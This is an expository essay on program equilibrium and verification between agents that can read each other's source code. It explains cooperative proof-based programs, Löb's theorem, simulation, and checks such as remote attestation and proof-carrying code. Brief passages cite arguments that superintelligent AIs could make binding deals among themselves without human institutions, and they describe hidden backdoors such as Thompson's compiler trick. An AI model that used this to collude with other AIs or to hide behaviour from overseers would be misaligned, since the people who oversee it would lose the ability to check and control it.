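# Would agents that can read each other's source code need trust, norms or culture?

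## The question and the argument behind it

People rely on trust, reputation, social norms and a common culture when they deal with strangers, largely because they cannot inspect each other's minds. Game theorists and writers on artificial intelligence have considered agents that can read each other's source code before they act. According to one argument, highly capable agents of this kind would not need trust, norms or culture, and a society of them would be worth little for that reason.

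Consider two traders who have never met and live several days apart by bad road. One has salt and wants to trade it for grain, which the other has and would trade for salt. If they are human, each has little more than the other's letter to go on, and a dishonest trader could write the same letter as an honest one. Now suppose that both are programs, and that each can read the other's source code before either ships anything. Source code here means the full specification of how an agent decides, whether that is a written program or the weights of a neural network (the numbers set by training) together with the software that runs them. *Inspection* means reading another agent's source code to learn how it will act.

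The human traders may well fail to make a deal they both want, while the programs seem much more likely to make one. The obstacles the humans face help explain why.

### Why a good deal can fail

In *The fundamental problem of exchange* (2000), the economic historian Avner Greif asked why two people would pass up a deal that benefits them both, and gave two reasons.

One is ignorance. The salt trader does not know what the grain trader will do, or whether his grain is any good. Suppose her salt is worth 1 to her, and his grain is worth 3 if it is sound and nothing if it is mouldy. Even if she were certain that he would send it, she would expect to gain from shipping her salt only if she put the chance of sound grain above one in three. He knows whether it is sound, but his word does not help her much, because he would call it sound either way.

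The other reason is that people cannot fully bind themselves. Greif points out that some time always passes between the two halves of an exchange, so whoever performs second can take the benefit and give nothing in return. David Hume described this problem in the eighteenth century with an example of two neighbouring farmers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) takes up. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by harvesting both crops together, but once the first crop is in, its owner has no reason to help his neighbour the next day. Both can see this coming, so each works alone and both lose corn. Neither farmer is in doubt about what the other will do, but the first cannot make a *verifiable commitment*, one that binds his future conduct and that his neighbour can check before helping him.

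Even honest and well-informed traders can have a further difficulty when several arrangements would suit them, because they have to settle on the same one. They could meet at the ford or at the hill market, and measure by the sack or by weight. The philosopher David Lewis called such situations coordination problems in his 1969 book *Convention*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and do not care which of two restaurants they go to, as long as they go to the same one. Often the parties do care a little. When a telephone call drops, each caller would rather the other rang back and paid for the call, but would sooner pay than not talk at all, and if both ring at once, both get the busy signal. Setting the price of salt in grain is a similar problem. Both traders may prefer either one sack for one or two for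 three to no deal, but they will still disagree about which it should be.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of the trouble over binding oneself is the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, but the game also fits trade, where cooperating means shipping one's goods and defecting means keeping them. Suppose, ignoring the mould, that each trader values their own goods at 1 and the other's at 3, and decides without seeing what the other has done. The salt trader's payoff comes first in each pair.

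| | Grain trader ships | Grain trader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Salt trader ships** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Salt trader keeps** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both traders ship, each ends up with goods worth 3. If neither ships, each keeps their own goods, worth 1. If only the grain trader ships, the salt trader has both goods, worth 3 + 1 = 4, and the grain trader has 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with the same structure, in which two people would each rather have the other's cap, and remarks that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

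If the grain is on its way, the salt trader gets 3 by shipping her salt and 4 by keeping it. If it isn't, she gets 0 by shipping and 1 by keeping. Either way she should keep the salt, because it is worth 1 to her. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. The same reasoning holds for the grain trader, so both keep their goods and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by shipping. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player would gain by changing alone.

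She can reach this result knowing only her own payoffs, so learning more about the grain trader's move would not save the deal. Even if a spy in his yard confirmed that the carts had left, she would still do better to keep her salt. Cooperating can be her better choice only if what he does depends on what she does.

Taking turns does not bring that about, for the same reason it fails for Hume's two farmers. If the salt trader sends her salt first, the grain trader gets 3 for sending his grain and 4 for keeping it, so he keeps it. The salt trader can work this out beforehand, so she keeps her salt, because sending it would leave her with 0 instead of the 1 she already has.

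### How people manage

People do trade with strangers, and they have built up a good many ways of doing it.

Agents who know little about each other can rely on reputation and signals. *Reputation* is what others believe about an agent based on its past conduct. A *costly signal* is an act that reveals a hidden quality because agents without that quality could not perform it. For example, a merchant's stone counting-house shows visitors that he is solvent, since a bankrupt could not have built it.

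Reputation also helps when people cannot bind themselves, because a trader with future business to lose has a reason to keep his word today. Greif argues more generally that institutions, including courts and norms, make commitment possible by linking a person's past conduct to later reward. A *norm* is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and hold one another to. If grain traders shun anyone who has taken salt and sent nothing back, keeping the grain may no longer be worth 4.

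None of this makes the outcome certain, but people usually go ahead anyway. *Trust* is relying on someone who could let you down, without having made sure that they won't. *Assurance* is relying on them after establishing that they will not, or cannot, let you down. A trader who ships goods on the basis of a letter and a good feeling is trusting the other party, but would have some assurance if he held the other's silver as a pledge.

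When several arrangements would be acceptable, people use conventions to settle on one. A *convention* is a regularity that each person follows because the others do, where another regularity would have served as well, like driving on the right. This shortens Lewis's definition, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) says is still arguably the received view in philosophy. A convention often becomes a norm, but people have different reasons for following the two. A driver on the wrong side of the road risks a collision even if nobody would reproach him, whereas the grain trader who keeps both lots of goods comes out ahead unless somebody holds it against him.

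*Culture*, finally, is the knowledge, habits and forms of expression that agents acquire from one another and pass on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Evolution* defines it similarly, as any socially learned information, including norms and languages. Culture bears on all three difficulties because most people learned their conventions and norms from others. A woman who grew up in the salt trade knows how much a sack holds, what a handshake commits her to and which families cheat, because somebody told her.

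*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives a similar list of capabilities to build so that artificial agents can cooperate: understanding of other agents, communication, commitments and institutions. It treats norms as informal institutions.

### The traders as programs

Philosophers had a version of the readable agent before computer scientists did. David Gauthier called a player transparent if others can see its intentions completely. Nobody thinks people are transparent in this sense, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them "translucent" because they predict one another fairly well. Firms or countries that have to deliberate in public may be easier to see through than individuals. But an agent may not act on an intention that others can see. The salt trader may sincerely intend to ship if the grain trader does, and he may see that she intends it. He still needs a reason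 to expect her to go through with it once his grain is in her warehouse and she would gain by changing her mind.

With programs the gap closes, at least in the model, because the rule the grain trader has read is the rule that will run. The model is the *program game*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a set of submitted programs in which no player can gain by replacing only their own. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use "program" broadly enough to include company bylaws and government constitutions. The model requires only that the rule decides the move and that the other side can read it.

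Players in a program game can choose rules that were of no use in the original game. The salt trader can submit a program that ships if and only if it can verify that the grain trader's program will ship. If the grain trader then submits a program that keeps the grain, hers will keep the salt, and he will get 1 instead of 4. If his program ships on the same condition as hers, each trader can get 3, provided that the two programs do not just wait for each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that manage this without being copies of one another, and that never cooperate with an opponent who defects.

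Inspection would seem to help with ignorance too. A grain-trading program that reports mould truthfully could let the salt trader read its reporting code. A defender of the argument can also say that two fast programs would need no custom to settle where to meet and at what price, because they would bargain over both each time.

### The argument in five premises

From here the argument goes on to agents much more capable than the two traders. A *superintelligent* agent is one that far exceeds the best human minds at practically every kind of thinking. Set out in full, the reasoning has five premises:

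1. Inspection and verifiable commitment can secure cooperation.
2. Superintelligent agents will be able to inspect each other and to commit themselves verifiably.
3. Trust, reputation, costly signals, conventions, norms and culture would then have no work to do.
4. Agents drop practices that do no work.
5. A society without these practices has little or no value.

The conclusion is that a society of superintelligent agents would have little or no value.

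Premise 1 is a claim in game theory that one can prove or refute for a given game and set of programs, while premise 2 is a forecast about technology.

"Work" in premise 3 means helping agents past one of the difficulties the traders faced: ignorance of each other, the inability to bind themselves, and the choice among several acceptable arrangements. The premise needs its own support because it covers conventions and all of culture, as well as cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. For trust, that support is easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* observes that we would not need to trust people if we had a guarantee that they would come through for us.

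Premise 4 could come true because agents notice that a practice burdens them without any benefit and give it up, or because they keep it out of fondness and are outcompeted by rivals who do not. Either way, the result would be *thin sociality*, in which agents deal with each other only through checked agreements, without trust, shared rules or shared ways of life. Premise 5 is a judgement about the worth of such a society. Without it, the other premises amount to a prediction that the future will differ from the present, which need not bother anyone.

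Several writers have defended parts of this argument, but none puts forward all five premises. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that direct inspection could replace displays that use up resources, and that activities such as play, art and friendship might disappear once they stopped being adaptive, leaving a world with far less of what gives life value. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested in a December 2025 talk that many human values would largely disappear if AIs could monitor each other's minds well enough to stop worrying about defection, and added that this might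 be a good thing.

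## Program equilibrium: cooperation between programs that read each other

A program game can be built on any ordinary game, called the base game, that has a finite set of moves for each player and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Each player submits a program. They submit at the same time, so nobody can read a rival's program and then rewrite their own. Each program receives the text of all the programs, including its own, and outputs a move or a probability for each move. The players then receive the base game's payoffs for the result.

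When n players submit the programs p_1 to p_n, player i's expected payoff is U_i(p_1, …, p_n). The programs form a program equilibrium if no player i could raise U_i by replacing only p_i. This is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves.

The programs also have to stop. If each began by running the other to see what it did, neither would ever reach a decision. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids this problem by allowing only programs without loops, which always finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows any program but reduces a player's payoff the longer its program runs. If the program takes t steps, the payoff is multiplied by δ^t, for some δ slightly below 1. If it never halts, the player gets nothing.

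Tennenholtz named program equilibrium, but others had studied it earlier. The economist Preston McAfee described the setting in 1984, J. V. Howard (1988) arrived at it independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Ariel Rubinstein discussed it in a 1998 book. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Daniel Filan (2026), in episode *49* of the podcast AXRP, that all the early papers found the same simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

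### Programs that recognise their own copies

The program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. It relies on John von Neumann's idea, which Tennenholtz cites, that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Howard wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when its input was its own text and "Different Program" otherwise.

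Suppose the salt trader and the grain trader both submit this program. The two texts match, so both programs ship and each trader gets 3. If the grain trader submits a different program instead, the texts no longer match, so the salt trader's program keeps the salt. He then gets 1 if his new program keeps the grain and 0 if it ships. Both are worse than 3, so he has no reason to change. The same is true for the salt trader, so the two programs are an equilibrium.

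Unlike in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, his choice affects her move. The payoffs are the same, and neither trader has become kinder. The programs compare two files and follow a fixed rule. As Filan points out, they do not calculate what is good for their owners. The traders' self-interest matters only when they choose which program to submit.

The comparison is too strict. If the grain trader leaves an extra space at the end of a line, his program will run exactly as before, but the texts will no longer match. Both programs will defect, and each trader will get 1. Howard had already noticed this problem, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011). The texts will also fail to match if one program contains an extra comment, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Oesterheld gives the example of a trader who writes "if the programs are different,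 defect; otherwise cooperate", which is the same rule in another order.

So the traders would have to agree on an exact text beforehand, or give their programs a list of acceptable texts that somebody had compiled in advance. Comparing the programs' behavior instead of their text would not always work, because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Looser checks on the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thought the winner had included the right words and defected anyway.

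### Programs that look for a proof

A better program would check whether the opponent is going to cooperate, regardless of how its code is written. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study one called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so a claim about what a program will output becomes a claim about numbers, which the system may be able to prove.

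DUPOC(k) checks every string of up to k characters to see whether it is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC(k). It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. It finds a proof easily if the opponent always cooperates and k is not tiny, but there is none to find if the opponent always defects. As long as the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so its owner never gets 0.

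Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other when k is large. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. A proof seems to require following one search inside another forever, so that both searches would run out and both programs would defect. When Critch and colleagues put the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% answered that both programs would defect.

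The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. □C means "there is a proof of C". Löb showed that if a system can prove □C → C (if there is a proof of C, then C is true), it can prove C itself. A system can therefore prove □C → C only for statements it can prove anyway. This is odd, because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove □C → C for any statement.

Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. A proof of C would include a proof that the salt trader's program cooperates, so the grain trader's program would cooperate. It would also include a proof that the grain trader's program cooperates, so the salt trader's program would cooperate too. Therefore, if C is provable, C is true (□C → C). Since this follows from the programs' code, the proof system can prove □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove C. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's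 Dilemma*, which calls its version of the program FairBot, credits this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

Löb's own argument, applied to the two programs, has four steps:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if there is a proof of Ψ, then both programs cooperate", or in symbols Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. It gives a proof of □Ψ → C, because that is what Ψ amounts to. The system can also check the proof of Ψ and so prove □Ψ. Putting the two together gives a proof of C.
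3. A proof of C makes both programs cooperate. So if there is a proof of Ψ, then both programs cooperate.
4. But step 3 is Ψ. We have therefore proved Ψ, so there is a proof of it, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

Neither program has to go first, because this proof uses only the fact that each program would act on a proof if it found one. The students mistakenly assumed that a proof must trace the programs' searches, one nested inside another.

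### What the limit on proof length adds

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, and a program that searched all of them might never stop. A real program therefore has to limit its search, here to proofs of at most k characters. With that limit, the four steps may not hold as written, because step 2 builds a longer proof out of a shorter one, and the longer proof might exceed the limit.

Andrew Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version that keeps track of length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □_m p(k) for "there is a proof of p(k) with at most m characters". Suppose the system can prove that, for every k,

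□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is some threshold above which the system can prove p(k) for every k. In the form that Critch and colleagues later used, f has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, since it takes about log k digits just to write k down. For two copies of DUPOC(k), f(k) is simply k.

One proof covers every k above the threshold, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. So once k is large enough, the proof of cooperation is shorter than k characters, and the programs find it.

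Critch also showed that two programs can cooperate without being copies of each other. A program is *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. The limit is k plus an allowance G that increases with the length of the opponent's code, so that a program doesn't fail the test just because it is long. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs with large enough limits cooperate. Different people can write them in different languages, and extra spaces in the code don't matter.

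Two copies of DUPOC are also an equilibrium. Each trader gets 3, and the only higher payoff is the 4 that goes to a lone defector. No program can get that against DUPOC, so neither trader can gain by switching to another program. However, DUPOC defects against some programs that would have cooperated, because their code is too tangled for a proof of k characters.

DUPOC cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though defecting would earn it 4, which might look like goodwill. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a constant defector. A constant cooperator fails that test, so PrudentBot defects and earns 4. It still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies.

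The searches would be impractically slow if the programs checked strings in alphabetical order, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second.

### The mirror image, and what happens when the two meet

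CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the opposite default. CUPOD(k) looks for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. With k at 10, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about the opponent. It finds the proof and defects if k is a billion.

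CUPOD defects only after proving that its opponent will defect, so it never takes advantage of an opponent that cooperates. But two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when k is large, for the same reason that two copies of DUPOC cooperate. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both copies find it.

Critch and colleagues warn that human institutions could have the same problem. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they let each other see how they make decisions, each may become confident that the other will defect, and defect for that reason. Transparency therefore helps only if the organisations have the right default for when they can't predict each other's choices.

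They conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but could not prove it. CUPOD is DUPOC with cooperation and defection swapped, which suggests an argument from symmetry, but they had no guarantee that the proof system treated the two moves alike. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by specifying a proof system that does. In their system, the names of the two moves stand for the numbers 0 and 1, and the axioms don't specify which is which. Swapping the names throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

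It follows that DUPOC's search and CUPOD's search either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, but CUPOD would defect because it had found its own proof. A sound formal system cannot prove a false statement, so both searches must fail. Each program then takes its default action. DUPOC defects and gets 4, and CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. This result holds for every k, and Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

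The table gives the payoff to the player who submits the program on the left, for large k.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **DUPOC** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A trader choosing between DUPOC and CUPOD would do better with DUPOC, whichever of the two the other trader submits. A pair with one of each program is not an equilibrium, because the trader who submitted CUPOD could get 3 instead of 0 by switching to DUPOC.

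The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It cooperates with DUPOC, but only after its own search of up to k characters fails. To prove that the program will cooperate, DUPOC has to prove that this search fails, which may take more than k characters. Whether k characters are enough depends on an unsolved problem in logic about how long such proofs have to be.

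### Programs that run each other

Proofs about a program may be hard to find, especially if the program is a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give this as a reason to prefer simulation, in which a program runs its opponent and responds to what the opponent does. The obstacle is that if two programs each start by running the other, the simulations never end.

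Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, used randomness to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. He compares it to *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

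Suppose both traders submit this program. With probability ε, the salt trader's program ships at once. Otherwise it runs the grain trader's program, which ships at once with probability ε and otherwise runs the salt trader's program again, and so on. Eventually one run ships without calling another. The run that called it copies this and ships too, as does each earlier run, so both traders are certain to ship. Each run is the last with probability ε, so the chain has 1/ε runs on average, or 100 if ε is 0.01.

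Now suppose the grain trader submits a constant defector instead. Her program ships with probability ε, when he gets 4, and otherwise copies his defection, when he gets 1. He can expect

4ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

Defecting would give him 1 + 3ε and cooperating would give him 3, so he gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 2/3. If ε is 0.01, defecting would give him 1.03.

He might do better by shipping some of the time. With the payoffs used here, shipping always costs a trader 1 and always brings the other 3. If his program ships with probability q, hers ships with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so he can expect

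1 − q + 3(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

When ε is below 2/3, this increases with q, and it reaches 3 when he always ships. His program also cannot behave well in the simulation and badly in the real exchange, because in the model it receives the same input both times and cannot tell them apart.

A larger ε means fewer runs but gives more away to defectors. Against a constant defector, the salt trader gets 1 − ε, slightly less than the 1 she would get with DUPOC. But she needs no proof system, and she can use the program against opponents whose code nobody understands, as long as she can run that code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether programs of different kinds cooperate with one another.

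### More than two players

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. Each simulated program would either move at once, with probability ε, or start two more simulations, so each simulation would lead to 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is small, this is nearly 2, and the number of simulations can grow without end.

A program could avoid this by simulating just one of the others, picked at random. That is enough in some games, but Cooper and colleagues give an example where it is not. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 each, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. A lone defector gets 11, or 8 if player 1 takes 3 away. The defector ends up worse off than under cooperation only if the other player also defects,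 which reduces the 8 to 5.

Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may be cheating, or its program may have simulated player 3, seen player 3 cheat, and defected as a punishment. Player 1's program cannot tell which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues' solution requires all the programs to read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves at once. If it is T, the program simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence with lower counts. The simulations are therefore never more than T deep, so they end. They also give each program the record of an imaginary repeated game with T earlier rounds, which shows who defected first.

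With shared random numbers, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player gets more than the others could force on them. Without shared random numbers, they can still do this in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in this example and in the traders' game. But Cooper and colleagues proved that in other games, simulation-based programs without shared randomness cannot sustain some outcomes that programs that compare texts can. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain without it.

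### The folk theorem

If we ignore fragility, Tennenholtz proved exactly what program equilibria can achieve in any finite game when programs can compare their texts. Game theorists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*, and stating this one requires two definitions.

A list of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if the players can get those payoffs on average by each choosing a move, or probabilities over moves, independently of the others. It is *individually rational* if no player i gets less than the threat point

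v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's strategies of i's payoff).

Player i's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i when player i makes the best possible reply. The theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least their minmax payoff.

To prove that every such outcome is an equilibrium, Tennenholtz wrote a single program for all the players to submit. It contains each player's part in the desired outcome and, for each player i, the strategies the others can use to hold i's payoff to at most v_i. The program compares the text of the other players' programs with its own. If they all match, it plays its owner's part in the desired outcome. If player i's text is different, it plays its owner's part in punishing i. A player who submits a different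 program therefore gets at most v_i, which is no more than the desired outcome gives that player.

Conversely, no equilibrium gives a player less than their threat point, v_i. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game has a mixture of moves that secures at least v_i whatever the other does. A player who was getting less could do better by submitting a program that ignored the other's text and played that mixture.

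In the traders' game the threat point is 1 for each, because either can guarantee 1 by keeping their own goods and the other can prevent them from getting more. So 3 each is an equilibrium payoff, but so are many others. Suppose the salt trader always ships and the grain trader ships half the time. The salt trader gets 1.5 on average and the grain trader gets 3.5. This lopsided split can also result from a program equilibrium, because the salt trader would get at most 1 if she submitted any other program. Even though the traders can read each other's programs, they still have to choose among these equilibria.

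Game theorists had long known a similar result for repeated games between the same players. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet state in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency (2007)* that patient players can sustain every individually rational payoff that is feasible or an average of feasible ones. Players in a repeated game cooperate because the others could punish a defection in a later round. Programs don't need later rounds because the punishment is part of the same move.

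Repeated play has one advantage over Tennenholtz's programs in that the players can take turns. Two people whose calls keep dropping would both be happy to take turns ringing back, but if each decides independently, they will sometimes both ring and sometimes both wait. Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices. Fortnow reports that Kalai and colleagues proved a version that does, and Fortnow himself proved another for programs whose payoffs shrink as they use more computing time.

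### Mutual defection is still possible

Suppose each trader submits a program that keeps the goods whatever it reads. No other program the salt trader could submit would make his program ship, so she cannot get more than 1, and the same is true for him. Mutual defection is therefore also a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any pair of definite moves that is a Nash equilibrium of the base game is also an equilibrium of the program game, because the players can submit programs that make those moves unconditionally.

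So premise 1 is correct about what inspection can do, at least for programs that receive each other's complete and accurate source code. Two self-interested traders with no shared past, no expectation of dealing with each other again and no goodwill can get 3 each in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They can still get 1 each if they submit the wrong programs.

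## Verification: what one agent can establish about another

In a program game, each player gets the others' true source code. Two agents who meet outside such a game have to get the code from each other, and either may gain by handing over false code. Premise 2 of the argument is that superintelligent agents will be able to check each other anyway.

Soares and Yudkowsky argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs could find ways to guarantee deals with each other. They are replying to the hope that AIs would need a rule of law among themselves, and that it would protect human property too. They are not sure there will be several AIs of similar ability, since one might dominate early or several might merge. But if there are, two of them could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be readable if that proves hard, or jointly build a successor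 that both trust. They admit this may seem like a lot of trouble, but think guaranteed deals could be worth an enormous amount. They do not describe how the checking would work.

Suppose the salt trader has read the grain trader's program. Before she relies on it, she has to know that the text she read is the code that is running, and that this code determines what the program will do. She also has to work out correctly what it will do, and know that nothing outside the code, such as a hidden copy or a later change, will undo what it does. If she is wrong about any of these, he can cheat her.

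### Is this the code that is running?

The grain trader could send her the text of an honest program and run a dishonest one. Asking the running program for its source would not help, since a dishonest program can print an honest program's text.

He might even be wrong about his own program. People write source code in a language they can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a corrupt compiler can add a back door to a program without leaving a trace in the program's source. Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, altered a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the result would also accept a password of his. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed. But the compiler was itself written in C, so people used the existing compiler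 to compile each new version. Thompson therefore added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's source and inserted both alterations into the new version. Once he had compiled this, he could delete both from the source, and every compiler that people built from the clean source with the altered compiler would still contain them.

His moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick works in any program that handles other programs, even a processor's microcode, and that it is harder to detect at lower levels.

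*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) partially answers Thompson. It proposes compiling the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then using the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect is clean, this should reproduce its executable file bit for bit. An attacker could pass the test only by corrupting both compilers in matching ways.

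That helps someone who has the executable file. For a program on somebody else's machine, the main technique is *remote attestation*. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The salt trader can compare that measurement with one she computes from the code she has read.

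This technology has improved quickly for AI. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that the protection did not yet cover jobs that run on several graphics processors, as large models do. The August benchmark describes a system that also encrypts the links between the graphics processors. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), encrypting the link between the main processor and the graphics processor slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and a model with 70 billion hardly at all. Several companies already sell the service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one run by Microsoft, whose published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software around it and its standing instructions.

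*AI Security Priorities* (2026) cautions that running a model inside a sealed environment is not enough, because the prompts, the weights in memory and the outputs also need protection. Proving something about a program is also harder while keeping it secret, as a trader with trade secrets might well want to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that such proofs still need research before a regulator could depend on them.

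So the salt trader can get good evidence about which code is running, as long as the chip is sound. She now relies for this on whoever made the grain trader's chip, rather than on the grain trader. Superintelligent agents could make their own chips, but then each would have to inspect the other's, and Thompson's remark about microcode would apply.

### Does the code settle the behaviour?

In a program game, an agent's source code shows how it will act, because a program's only input is the text of the programs. An agent in the world also acts on what it remembers, what people tell it and what it sees. The same network can behave differently under different instructions, which is a good reason for Microsoft's policy to list the instructions along with the model. If an agent keeps learning, a reader can see from its code how it will learn, but to predict its behavior she would also need to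 know what it will experience. And if the code makes random choices, reading it reveals only their probabilities.

A program can also behave well except in one rare case. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay on how AI agents might safely exchange code, describes how a new maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, slipped in a vulnerability that took effect only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin. The behaviour was in the code, but a reader would have had to think of those circumstances to find it.

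The traders can reduce this problem by limiting their programs' inputs. If the program that decides on the shipment receives only the other program's text, the salt trader has one case to check. A general-purpose agent that operates in the world for years could meet far more cases than anyone could list.

### Can the reader work out what the code does?

A theorem published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 limits what one agent can establish by reading another's source code. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others don't.

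The reason is easy to see in the traders' case. Suppose the salt trader had a method that could always tell whether a program ships. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q first and then ships. The new program ships only if Q eventually finishes, so her method would tell her whether Q finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every Q. (Strictly, these theorems concern machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but usually far too many to check one by one.)

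But she doesn't need a method that works for every program. She can refuse to ship unless she can verify his program, as DUPOC does, and leave it to him to write one that she can verify. He could use a restricted language, such as Tennenholtz's programs without loops, or he could attach a proof. Attaching a proof is called *proof-carrying code*, a term that the computer scientist George Necula introduced in his doctoral thesis. Programmers usually know best why their programs work, so they write the formal proofs, which may be very hard to find. The reader runs a small checker to confirm that each step follows one of a fixed set of rules. Checking is fast, and the reader doesn't have to trust the programmer.

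*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes two ways engineers have dealt with the gap between source and machine code that Thompson exploited. One is to prove the compiler correct, as the makers of CompCert did. The other is to have the compiler translate the proof along with the program, so the reader can check the machine code directly.

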